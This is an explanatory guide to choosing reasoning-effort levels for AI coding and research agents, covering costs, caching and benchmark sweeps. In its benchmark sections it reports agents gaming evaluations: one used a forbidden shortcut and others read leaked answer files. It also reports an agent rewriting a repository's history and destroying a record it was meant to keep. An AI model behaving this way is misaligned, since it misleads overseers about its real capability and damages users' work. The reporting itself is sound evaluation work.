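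Newer models also do more at lower levels. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 at medium matches or exceeds Opus 5 at high on its coding and knowledge-work evaluations. It also says that Fable 5 at lower levels often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. These comparisons don't show that medium is enough for a given task. Opus 5.5 at medium is a sensible replacement if Opus 5 at high already handled the job well, but the comparison gives little reason to expect it to succeed where Opus 5 at high kept failing.

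A lower effort level also doesn't always mean less work. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, so moving from Opus 5 at high to Opus 5.5 at medium is a smaller reduction than it looks.

Medium also has an advantage for oversight. In the tests on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Claude made more choices on its own at higher levels and returned a starting point sooner at lower levels. Anthropic recommends the lower levels when a person reviews each result and steers the next step. A reviewer with time to do this can correct a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it.

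### Picking the first level to test

The vendors' advice for specific tasks is more useful than their defaults, and the vendors agree on most points. The table combines their advice into a first level to test for each kind of task.

| Task | First level to test | Vendor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, extraction or looking up a fact | none, minimal or low, whichever is the lowest available | OpenAI lists classification and fast retrieval under none; Google says that such requests don't need thinking |
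| A rename, first sketch or other small job that a person reviews at once | low | Anthropic lists these under low |
| A new feature or agent task with a clear scope | medium | Anthropic recommends medium for this work on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; OpenAI lists agentic coding under medium |
| A bug fix in existing code, or work with many edge cases | high | Anthropic lists this under high; OpenAI does the same for complex debugging |
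| A long agent run without close supervision | high, then xhigh | Anthropic starts Fable 5.2 at high; OpenAI reserves xhigh for cases where tests show a clear benefit |
| A security review or an exceptionally hard problem | xhigh, then max | OpenAI lists security review under xhigh; Anthropic lists finding vulnerabilities under max |

The recent Gemini Flash models stop at high, so the last three rows all mean high for them.

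Some models need a different starting point. For Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic advises starting at xhigh for coding and agent work, one level above the API's default. For Sonnet 5.5, it suggests medium for well-specified agent tasks and high for harder or longer ones. For Haiku 5.5, the suggested starting level is medium for most work, including agentic coding, and high for longer agent tasks. Sonnet 5.5 may be a better use of the same money than Haiku 5.5 at xhigh or max, so it is worth comparing the two before paying for those levels.

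Anthropic gives conflicting advice for Opus 5.5. In its help article for the Claude app, it recommends trying xhigh first for complex coding and agentic tasks on Opus 4.7 or newer. In its Claude Code guide, it recommends that people moving from Opus 5 start at medium. The Claude Code advice is specific to the model and based on a stated comparison, so it makes sense to test medium and high first, and to add xhigh only if high still leaves work unfinished or unchecked.

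Max is a poor starting point on any model. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic finds that max often costs more than xhigh for only a small gain, and recommends it only for testing how much the model can do and for unusual jobs with no practical limit on time or spending. Claude Code also discourages regular use of max by applying it only to the current session, unless the user sets it through an environment variable.

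Many long tasks fit more than one row. OpenAI lists agentic coding under both medium and high and advises testing both, depending on how complex the task is. Medium is a reasonable level to test first if automatic tests or a person will catch a mistake before it does harm, but high is better if the agent's own checks are the only safeguard. For example, the agent fixing `auth.ts` could start at medium, because the tests expose a bad fix within seconds. The same agent should start at high if it is moving customer records to a new database overnight.

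## Working out what an effort level costs

A higher effort level changes how many tokens the model uses, as OpenAI explains, but not the price of each token, so finding its cost means counting tokens. On a long agent run, a reasoning token can be billed many times, because the model generates it once and then reads it again in each later request.

### The bill for one run

The model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the agent's software sends the whole conversation again each time. Prompt caching makes this affordable. The vendor stores the processed form of the conversation and charges much less to reuse it when the next request starts with exactly the same text.

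Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the prices for Claude Opus 5.5 as of December 2026. A million tokens cost $4 as ordinary input, $5 when written to the five-minute cache, $0.20 when read from it, and $20 as output.

Suppose an agent on this model makes 100 requests. The first contains 25,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and task description. Each reply contains 500 visible tokens, mostly tool calls, and each tool result adds 1,500 tokens. The table compares averages of 1,000 and 3,000 reasoning tokens per request, assuming all the reasoning stays in the conversation.

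| Part of the bill | 1,000 reasoning tokens per request | 3,000 reasoning tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input, written to the cache | 322,000 tokens, $1.61 | 520,000 tokens, $2.60 |
| Cached input | 17.03 million tokens, $3.41 | 26.73 million tokens, $5.35 |
| Reasoning | 100,000 tokens, $2.00 | 300,000 tokens, $6.00 |
| Visible output | 50,000 tokens, $1.00 | 50,000 tokens, $1.00 |
| Total | $8.02 | $14.95 |

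Tripling the reasoning adds $6.93 to the cost, an 86% increase. Of that, $4.00 is for generating the extra tokens and $2.93 is for storing them and reading them again.

Higher effort usually adds requests too, since the agent opens more files and runs more checks. If the agent with 3,000 reasoning tokens per request makes 150 requests instead of 100, the bill rises from $14.95 to $26.12. The 50% increase in requests raises the bill by 75% because the later requests include the longest conversations. An estimate that counts only the extra reasoning tokens per request will be too low.

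Users can replace these illustrative numbers with their own. Each response from Anthropic includes a usage record with a separate count of reasoning tokens, even if the reasoning is hidden. It also gives the number of tokens written to the cache and read from it.

### Why old reasoning costs money

The reasoning from the first request is part of the input to the other 99, the reasoning from the second is part of the input to 98, and so on. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per request, the model generates 100,000 reasoning tokens in total but processes 4.95 million tokens of earlier reasoning as input. With 3,000 per request, both figures triple, to 300,000 and 14.85 million.

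For *n* requests with *r* reasoning tokens each, the total cost of the reasoning is:

$$C = r\left[n\,p_{\text{out}} + (n-1)\,p_{\text{write}} + \frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}\,p_{\text{read}}\right]$$

The three prices are for output, cache writes and cache reads. The cache-read term matters little on a short job, but it grows with the square of the number of requests and becomes very important on a long one.

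The 4.95 million tokens cost $1.47 with caching and would cost $19.80 without it, at the ordinary input price. For the larger amount of reasoning, the figures are $4.40 and $59.40. Without caching, the whole run would cost $72.40 instead of $8.02 with the smaller amount of reasoning, and $116.00 instead of $14.95 with the larger amount, so a broken cache can add far more to the cost than a higher effort level.

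The price of cache reads also differs between models. Once a run reaches 200 requests on Opus 5.5, reading old reasoning costs about as much as generating it. This happens at about 100 requests on Opus 5, and also on GPT-6 Astra at the prices OpenAI listed in September 2026. On Fable 5.2, it takes about 400 requests, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 for cache reads and $40 for output.

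The example run with less reasoning would cost $14.28 on Opus 5, so moving it to Opus 5.5 saves 44%, although the input and output prices are only 20% lower. Anthropic estimates that typical workloads save 40%, which suggests the example has a realistic mix of tokens.

Long conversations can also trigger a surcharge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's input and cache prices double for prompts over 272,000 tokens. The example run would pass this limit at its 84th request with 1,000 reasoning tokens per request, but at its 51st with 3,000. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Opus 5.5 has no such surcharge. But Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens.

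### Waiting time, cut-off answers and usage limits

A model generates tokens one after another, so extra reasoning takes extra time. At an illustrative speed of 80 tokens per second, another 2,000 reasoning tokens per request adds 25 seconds, or about 42 minutes over 100 requests. Anthropic sells a faster mode for Opus 5.5 at twice the normal price, which can offset some of this delay.

Average response time doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. If one request in a hundred takes ten minutes, about 63% of 100-request runs will include at least one such wait. Anyone comparing effort levels should record the slowest runs as well as the average.

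A slow request can also raise the bill. The five-minute cache lifetime starts when a request begins, so a response that takes four minutes leaves about one minute to send the next request. A test suite that runs for six minutes also lets the cache expire. If the cache expires when the conversation is 300,000 tokens long, writing the conversation to the cache again costs $1.50 with Opus 5.5, instead of $0.06 to read it.

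Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, with writes at $8 per million tokens. Using it in the cheaper example run would add $0.97 to the bill, less than the $1.44 cost of one late cache miss, so it makes sense for agents that run slow tools or think for minutes at a time. Anthropic says Claude Code uses the one-hour cache automatically for the main conversation of subscribers who are within their plan's included usage.

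High effort also makes a request more likely to reach its output limit before any answer appears. On Opus 5.5, using up a 16,000-token limit this way costs $0.32, and the user pays again for the retry. Anthropic marks such responses with the stop reason `max_tokens` and suggests raising the limit if the task needed the reasoning, or lowering the effort if it didn't. For agentic coding on Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic recommends setting the limit to the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens, which adds no cost unless the model uses the extra tokens.

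For subscribers, the practical downside of extra effort is that it leaves less of their usage allowance for other work. If a high-effort job uses up the allowance on Wednesday, the remaining work has to wait until the allowance resets.

### Cost per success and the decision rule

A cheaper run can be worse value if it is more likely to fail. Cost per success accounts for this by dividing the average cost of a run by the share of runs that succeed. The average must include failed runs and any charge for a monitor that reads the runs.

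Suppose an agent costs $2 per run and succeeds 60% of the time at medium effort, and costs $4 per run and succeeds 75% of the time at high effort. The cost per success is $3.33 at medium and $5.33 at high. Medium is cheaper by this measure, which leaves out any cost of a failure beyond the price of the run.

Usually someone has to find the mistake, undo it and do the job another way. If a failure costs *L* on top of the run itself, the expected cost of a run with price *c* and success probability *p* is:

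$$E = c + (1-p)L$$

Raising the effort is worthwhile when the extra price is less than the gain in success probability times the cost of a failure:

$$c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{medium}} < (p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{medium}}) \times L$$

Here the extra price is $2 and the gain is 0.15, so high effort pays if a failure costs more than $13.33.

| Cost of a failure | Expected cost at medium | Expected cost at high | Cheaper level |
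|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | $4.00 | Medium |
| $5 | $4.00 | $5.25 | Medium |
| $50 | $22.00 | $16.50 | High |
| $500 | $202.00 | $129.00 | High |

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each failure, each failure costs at least $15. When a person will check and repair the work, the reviewer's time can easily cost more than the tokens. The `auth.ts` fix from earlier is different, because the tests reveal a bad edit within seconds and a rerun is cheap.

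The same rule shows how much a higher effort level has to raise the success rate to justify its cost. In the example bill, more reasoning added $6.93 to the run. The success rate would have to rise by about 14 percentage points if a failure costs $50, but only by about 1.4 points if a failure costs $500, and a difference that small is hard to detect with a small test.

Cost per success is a good guide when a reliable test catches every failure, the agent can try again, and each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. If the 60% success rate means that the agent always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying the failed tasks at medium won't solve any of them.

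If attempts are independent and someone reruns each task until it succeeds, each failure leads to another paid attempt. The expected cost becomes:

$$E = \frac{c + (1-p)L}{p}$$

In this case *L* covers only the cost of finding and cleaning up after each failed attempt, and high effort saves money once *L* exceeds $6. The threshold is lower because high effort also avoids some reruns.

Real prices can be much further apart. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that on 50 very hard coding tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at max effort, for $19.00 per task. If the score is treated as a success rate, each success costs about $47 at low and $61 at max, but max is the better choice when a failure costs more than about $70. This comparison skips the levels in between, one of which might be better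 than both, so the rule works best between neighbouring levels, starting from the cheapest.

A different model can also give the same result for less money. Martin found that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on a coding benchmark for a third of the cost. Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less at Fable 5's prices, so much of the saving came from doing less work and the rest from cheaper cache reads.

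### Changing effort within a task

Lowering the effort for the routine part of a task saves reasoning tokens, but the saving depends on how the software makes the change.

A top-level change sets a new effort value for the whole request. On many models this alters text near the start of the prompt, so the new request no longer matches the cached conversation. Anthropic demonstrates this with a short script on Opus 5.5, in which the second request, at medium effort, read 3,546 tokens from the cache, while the third, at low effort, read none and wrote all 3,546 to the cache again.

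Changing the effort level costs almost nothing in a short conversation, but an extra $1.44 in one of 300,000 tokens. If low effort saves 2,000 reasoning tokens per request, the agent spends about $0.05 less on output and cache writes each time, so it needs close to 30 routine requests to recover the $1.44.

A per-message change puts the new level in a message at the end of the conversation and leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the cache still works. Anthropic supports this on Opus 5 and on Fable 5.1 and the 5.2 and 5.5 models, though not on every cloud platform. OpenAI offers an equivalent called `configuration_update` on supported models from GPT-6 onwards.

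OpenAI's version makes a run harder to audit because, after an update, the effort field in each response still gives the original request-level setting. A log that records only this field could show "low" for a step that ran at "high", so the log also needs to include the updates.

If a model doesn't support per-message changes, a good time to change the level is during compaction, when the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, because most of the cached conversation becomes useless then anyway. Another option that keeps the cache is to add a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" to a single message. Prompting is less dependable for getting a model to think less. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, asking Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking.

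Subagents are another way to use less effort on part of a task, and Anthropic lists them as a typical use of the low level. Much of the saving comes from their shorter conversations. If the main agent makes 20 search requests with 300,000 tokens of history, the cache reads alone cost $1.20. If a subagent starts with a 10,000-token brief instead, writing the brief and reading it back costs about $0.09, and the subagent returns only its findings.

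This saving disappears if the software copies the whole conversation into a subagent at a different effort level. According to Martin, the copy can share the main agent's cache only if it has the same model, the same effort level and an identical start to its prompt. Low effort also has to be enough for the job. A subagent that stops after one search can give the main agent an incomplete answer, and higher effort in the main conversation won't help if the main agent accepts that answer without checking it.

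### When earlier reasoning disappears

Keeping old reasoning costs money, but it lets the agent see why it made its earlier choices. Anthropic keeps all of it by default on Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models. Its older models keep their reasoning during a series of tool calls, then drop it when the user sends a new message. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6, which by default keeps the reasoning from earlier user turns.

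Switching models can remove this reasoning. As Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, if a user plans with Fable 5.1 and then moves the conversation to Opus 5.5, Opus cannot read Fable's reasoning and answers without it. OpenAI likewise drops reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model. Lowering the effort on the same model avoids this. If a switch is necessary, the first model should write its plan and reasons in the visible reply, where the second can read them.

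The Claude Code bug of March 26 to April 10, 2026, shows what happens when an agent loses its reasoning partway through a job. It came from a change Anthropic made for sessions idle for more than an hour. Their cache had expired, so the next request would have to process the whole conversation again. Removing the old reasoning once, at that point, would make the request shorter and cheaper.

Instead, the software removed earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

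The bug also caused cache misses, because each deletion changed the text that the next request had to match. At Anthropic's standard rates, writing a token to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it. Anthropic believes these misses explain why some users reached their limits unusually fast. Raising the effort would have been a poor remedy, since users would have paid for more reasoning that the software then deleted.

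The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Finding the cause took more than a week. The bug appeared only in sessions that had once gone idle, and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid it in most command-line sessions.

Users who build their own agents can look for similar faults in the usage records. If cache reads fall suddenly during a long conversation, either the earlier text has changed or the cache has expired. On their newest models, Anthropic and OpenAI also return a field called `input_transformations`, which lists reasoning that the API has dropped. When an agent keeps repeating itself, it is worth checking both the cache reads and this field before blaming the effort level.

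## Testing whether more effort makes an agent more reliable

To apply the decision rule for raising the effort level, users need the success rate at each level, which they can measure with an effort sweep. The sweeps that companies and researchers published in 2026 differ in how much improvement they found from higher effort. They also used different tasks, and many of the sweeps were too small to distinguish a real gain from luck.

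### Running an effort sweep

1. Pick at least 20 tasks from the agent's real work, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Include some that the agent has failed.
2. Write checks that the agent can't see, and try them on solutions already known to be good or bad.
3. Fix the model version, prompt, tools, starting files and network access, so that only the effort level changes.
4. Run every task at least three times at each level, and mix the order of the levels.
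5. For each run, record whether it succeeded, what it cost, how long it took, why it stopped and what it changed without being asked.
6. Compare the levels task by task, and read the runs where the result changed.

Easy tasks can show how much longer an agent takes at high effort, but not whether the extra effort improves its results. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran a coding task and a set of maths problems three times each at low, medium and high effort. All eighteen runs got full marks, and high effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the coding task and a third longer on the maths.

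The checks need testing too. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a good method, used in Cognition's coding benchmark. Each task's author first tries to pass the checks with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one. The checks are too loose if the wrong solution passes and too strict if the valid one fails.

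FrontierCode also measures unrequested changes. Its scope check lists the files an agent may edit, limits the number of changed lines, and can use a language model to judge whether the changes are in the right place. An agent that fixes the bug but rewrites a neighbouring module can fail the task.

Limits on time, money or output can make high effort look worse than it is. Latitude, which runs its own benchmark of coding agents, found that its first max-effort run hit the output limit. It would have recorded this as a reasoning failure if it hadn't checked why the run stopped. If the agent will face the same limit in real use, the failure should count, but it needs a different fix from a reasoning failure.

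A sweep also needs many runs. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, it needs about 90 independent runs at each level if the success rate rises from 50% to 70%, and nearly 400 if it rises from 50% to 60%. When the budget is fixed, adding tasks is usually more informative than repeating the same ones, because repeated runs share the same difficulties. A few repeats still help find tasks on which the agent succeeds only some of the time.

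### The Ruby on Rails sweep

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) tested each model on 20 feature tickets, which are written requests for new functions in an existing application. The project behind Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, published the study in September 2026. Each model attempted every ticket three times at its default effort level and three times at its highest, so its success rate at each level comes from 60 runs.

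The margins below are 95% margins of error calculated from those results, on the assumption that all 60 runs are independent.

| Model and levels | Runs solved out of 60 | Change in percentage points | Total cost | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium to max | 21 to 32 | +18 ± 17 | $150 to $398 | 9 to 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium to max | 11 to 17 | +10 ± 15 | $45 to $221 | 11 to 30 |
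| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium to max | 0 to 16 | +27 ± 11 | $1.69 to $29 | 3 to 19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high to max | 19 to 19 | 0 ± 17 | $548 to $1,146 | 23 to 45 |
| Claude Opus 5, high to max | 15 to 19 | +7 ± 16 | $591 to $902 | 24 to 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium to high | 17 to 14 | −5 ± 16 | $175 to $191 | 27 to 25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, medium to max | 6 to 12 | +10 ± 13 | $158 to $782 | 12 to 20 |
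| Grok 4.6, high to xhigh | 9 to 10 | +2 ± 13 | $254 to $395 | 17 to 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high to max | 7 to 10 | +5 ± 12 | $23 to $33 | 27 to 39 |

GPT-6 Astra rose from 35% to 53%, a gain of 11 runs. If effort made no difference, luck would still produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The sweep compared nine models, though, so the chance that at least one would show such an unlikely gap by luck is about one in three. Astra probably did improve, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 36 percentage points.

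Luck is very unlikely to explain Luna's result. If effort had no effect, the chance of all 16 successes falling at the same effort level would be about one in 100,000. Luna also worked longer at max, taking 90 steps and running the test suite five times as often as at medium, where it took 19 steps and then guessed.

Most of the other changes are within the margin of error. Fable scored the same at both levels, but random variation could have masked a gain of up to 17 points from max. A large gain is less likely, though, because Fable failed the same tickets on the same check at both levels.

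The runs are only approximately independent. Three attempts at one ticket share its difficulties, so 60 runs on 20 tickets are weaker evidence of how the agent will handle new work than single runs on 60 tickets would be. Results can also vary between rounds of testing. Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 completed around 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official run.

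The models also started at different effort levels. OpenAI's models went up three levels, from medium to max, while the Claude models went up two and Gemini went up one. Reasoning tokens per step grew three- to eightfold for OpenAI's models and by about 60% for Claude Opus, but by only 3% for Gemini. Gemini's lower score is therefore poor evidence that more reasoning lowers scores. The three runs it lost were all on tickets it had solved in two of three attempts at medium.

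Kryukov and colleagues report total costs of about $4,100 at max effort and $2,250 at the default settings. The individual figures for the nine models add up to $4,097 and $1,946. The reported default total is probably higher because it includes two other models, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, which run at max by default. The nine models cost about 2.1 times as much at the higher effort levels and succeeded in 149 runs instead of 105. OpenAI's three models account for 33 of the 44 extra successes.

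### When more effort finds a forbidden shortcut

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first scored 37% at max effort, which would have put it second. Kryukov and colleagues then read its runs and found that it had used a forbidden shortcut. After they blocked the shortcut and repeated the sweep, the score fell to 17%. The score at default effort was 12% both times, so the shortcut had made a 5-point gain look like a 25-point gain. They searched all 2,300 of their recorded runs and found no other model that had tried it.

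*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem on a much larger scale. The researchers tested eight models on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks whose files accidentally included the finished solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. The researchers then removed the solutions, restricted network access and ran the same tasks again. These are the success rates for the seven models that have a low setting.

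| Model | Original tasks, low to highest level tested | Corrected tasks, low to highest level tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% to 77% | 59% to 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% to 73% | 50% to 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% to 84% | 48% to 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% to 80% | 57% to 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% to 93% | 55% to 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59% to 84% | 55% to 73% |
| Inkling | 18% to 66% | 25% to 55% |

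Sol's gain disappeared, and Sonnet 5 went from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 7. Kimi, DeepSeek and Inkling still improved by 15 points or more. Each model ran only 44 tasks, once per level, so the results for individual models are imprecise. The benchmark also counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, which penalises high effort. Even so, all eight models scored lower on the corrected tasks at their highest level, so much of the original gain probably came from finding answers rather than solving problems.

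A sweep that recorded only success rates would have missed this. If the success rate jumps at a higher effort level, it is worth reading several of the newly successful runs before paying for that level, especially if the agent has internet access or can see past solutions.

### Why extra effort can be wasted

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, economists' term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after using it. A car owner may know that the car now runs, but not whether it needed every repair on the bill. Similarly, a user can see that an agent fixed a bug at xhigh effort, but not whether the low setting would have been enough.

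Sun and colleagues estimated the waste by looking only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, and its average number of model calls rose from 15 to 28.

However, the lowest setting sometimes cost more than a higher one. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low. The extra calls made those tasks more than four times as expensive with reasoning off.

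The paper also found that models sometimes failed tasks at high effort that they had solved at a lower level. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks when it went from high to xhigh but lost eight. This is only weak evidence that more effort caused the failures, because a task with a 50% chance of success at both levels will be solved at the lower level and failed at the higher one a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues say such reversals occur about as often as chance would predict.

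Web research is a better example of extra effort bringing little improvement. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* compares effort levels on more than 150 research tasks, such as finding datasets and checking facts. Going from low to high effort lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 54.9% to 54.8%, Gemini 3 Flash's from 49.9% to 47.9% and GPT-5's from 49.6% to 48.1%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 improved, from 53.1% to 55.0%. High effort cost 47% more than low effort for Opus 4.5 and nearly three times as much for Gemini 3 Flash.

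With about 150 tasks, these differences are too small to show that more effort made any of the models worse, but users paid considerably more for no clear improvement. FutureSearch thinks the agents second-guessed good early findings, followed increasingly marginal sources and hedged simple answers. It didn't measure how often this happened, but the explanation is plausible because more thinking can't supply a fact that the search failed to find. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin found in *Rerank Before You Reason* that reordering search results by relevance often improved accuracy more than extra reasoning during the search. Improving a research agent's search tool may therefore be a better use of money than raising its effort setting.

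Two papers from 2025 describe other ways in which longer reasoning can go wrong. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by Gema and colleagues, presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason longer. In one task, someone has an apple and an orange, and the model is asked how many fruits they have. The question also includes an irrelevant probability. The answer is two, but Claude models were more likely to be distracted by the probability when they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted but tended to apply solutions from familiar problems that only looked similar. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose these failures, so the results don't indicate how common the failures are in ordinary work.

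Cuadron and colleagues, in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied 4,018 runs by coding agents. They define overthinking as reasoning about what would happen instead of acting and looking at the result. Some agents kept planning without acting, some issued several dependent actions without waiting for the first to finish, and some gave up because they predicted failure. Runs with more overthinking succeeded less often. Hard tasks may explain part of this link, since they can cause both long deliberation and failure.

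High effort isn't the same as overthinking in this sense, because an agent may spend the additional tokens on running tests, which is the opposite of what Cuadron and colleagues criticise. But those tests can be redundant. In Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both the lowest and highest effort levels, so the extra checks didn't change the outcome.

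Training can encourage this habit. Cognition noticed overthinking and excessive self-checking in an unfinished version of its coding model. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this behavior as an effect of reinforcement learning.

An agent with more time can also do more than the user requested. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At max effort, it checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a record it was supposed to preserve. Its run at a lower effort level passed.

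### Did Claude Opus 5 get worse above medium?

The most widely discussed example of extra effort hurting performance comes from FrontierCode. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the score from the best level, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort, where SitePoint reports that it scored 53.4% on the main set of tasks and 63.6% on the extended set. Its successor, Opus 5.5, also did best at medium, scoring 54.6% on the main set in an October 2026 listing by LLM Reference.

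The drop in Opus 5's score above medium effort may be tiny. SitePoint estimates the main score at high effort to be about 53%, less than half a point below medium. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 6 points between two levels. Picking the best of five levels also favours one that scored well by chance. The results are a good reason to try medium on similar coding work, but they don't establish that high effort hurts performance.

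A second pair of figures, 44.4% at xhigh and 43.3% at max, has circulated on Reddit as a FrontierCode result. The 44.4% figure matches Opus 5's score on a different benchmark, listed in LLM Reference's *Frontier-Bench v0.1*, so the pair probably doesn't come from FrontierCode.

Latitude repeats the explanation that the reported drop occurred because, at max effort, the model restructured code that nobody had asked it to change, which the benchmark penalised. A scope check like FrontierCode's would penalise such changes. However, Cognition's *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) says that Opus 5 tends to make targeted bug fixes rather than restructure code on a large scale.

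Latitude's own sweep also found better restraint at higher effort. Latitude had published a prediction that Opus 5 would do best at a middle level, then gave the model a bug to fix without running any tests. In 13 attempts at each level, Opus 5 never succeeded at low or medium, and succeeded once at high, 3 times at xhigh and 8 times at max.

In the failed runs, the model usually diagnosed the bug correctly but then rewrote a central file and broke something else. In the successful runs at max effort, it reread the code and made a narrow fix. Latitude's prompt told the model to change as little as possible, and Latitude suspects that higher effort mainly made the model follow this instruction more closely. It hasn't tested this, but adding a similar instruction is an easy precaution for anyone running an agent at high effort.

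### Which tasks benefit

The clearest gains from more effort appear when an agent leaves useful work undone at the lower setting. For example, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, August 2026) reported that Luna succeeded in 73% of its runs on small, self-contained Rails tasks at medium effort. It solved none of the larger feature tickets at that setting, because it stopped after a few minutes and guessed.

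AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was rated 1606 on it at high effort, 1693 at xhigh and 1720 at max, so most of the gain came from the step from high to xhigh. On the usual scale for such ratings, a judge would prefer the max version to the high one about 66% of the time, and to the xhigh one about 54% of the time.

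But a task's length alone doesn't reliably predict whether more effort will help. On AutomationBench, where agents carry out business processes that need dozens of linked actions, Opus 5 scored 24% at medium effort and only 26% at max. On Vending-Bench, a long simulation of running a business, Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than max, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Latitude also gave Opus 5 six bugs with the failing tests available, and the model solved all 18 runs at every effort level, though max effort cost 1.9 times as much as low. The tests let the model catch its mistakes at any level. Without tests, each success at max effort cost about $0.63, compared with $0.13 at low effort with tests. The comparison is rough because the runs without tests covered only one bug, but it suggests that giving an agent a way to check its work can be much cheaper than raising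 its effort.

This also helps explain the gains on the Rails feature tickets. An application's existing tests can show that the agent broke an old function, but not that it misunderstood what a new one should do. Someone choosing an effort level for a long job should therefore consider what the available tests would miss.

### Starting low and trying again

If a reliable check is available, the user can start at low effort and retry at the highest level only after a failure. Sun and colleagues found that this policy matched or beat a single attempt at the highest level for every model and benchmark they tested. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the policy gets two chances, and in their calculation its success rate can't fall below the single attempt's.

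They also made a fairer comparison on DeepSWE, using four runs of each of its 113 long programming tasks at each effort level. Every policy gets a second attempt if the first one fails. "Low" and "high" mean the low and xhigh settings, except for GLM-5.2, where they mean high and max.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3%, $0.03 | 57%, $0.31 | 71%, $0.43 |
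| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35%, $0.61 | 65%, $1.69 | 72%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60%, $1.69 | 77%, $3.80 | 80%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44%, $3.81 | 59%, $10.99 | 64%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53%, $4.78 | 58%, $5.50 | 62%, $6.14 |

All five models did better with more effort. This is stronger evidence about long tasks than the Rails sweep because it comes from more tasks and more runs. Starting at low effort was cheaper than using high effort twice but solved fewer tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the second high-effort attempt raised success by 3 points and cost an extra $2.25 per task. For Luna, starting at low effort saved only $0.12 and lowered success by 14 points, so there was little reason to do it.

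Letting the model choose its own effort level before starting would avoid the failed first attempt, but in Sun and colleagues' tests the model's choices weren't consistently better than random ones. A task's difficulty often isn't clear from its description.

Retrying is safe only if the software can discard the first attempt, as it can with the `auth.ts` fix. If a failed attempt could do permanent damage, it makes more sense to use a high effort level from the start.

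### Signs that the level is too low or too high

Saxton quotes a useful rule from Martin at Anthropic: when effort is too low, the model stops before it has enough evidence, and when effort is too high, it keeps deliberating when it has no new evidence to consider. Both problems are visible in the record of a run.

| What the record contains | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits code or answers before opening the relevant files | Too low | Go up one level |
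| It asks the user for information that it could have looked up | Too low | Go up one level |
| It declares success without running an available test | Too low | Go up one level, or require the test |
| It repeats a successful check although nothing has changed since | Too high | Go down one level |
| It finds a well-supported answer, then replaces it with a weaker one | Too high | Go down one level |
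| Time and cost rise, but the same tasks fail for the same reason | Effort isn't the limit | Return to the cheaper level and look for missing information, a poor tool or a more capable model |

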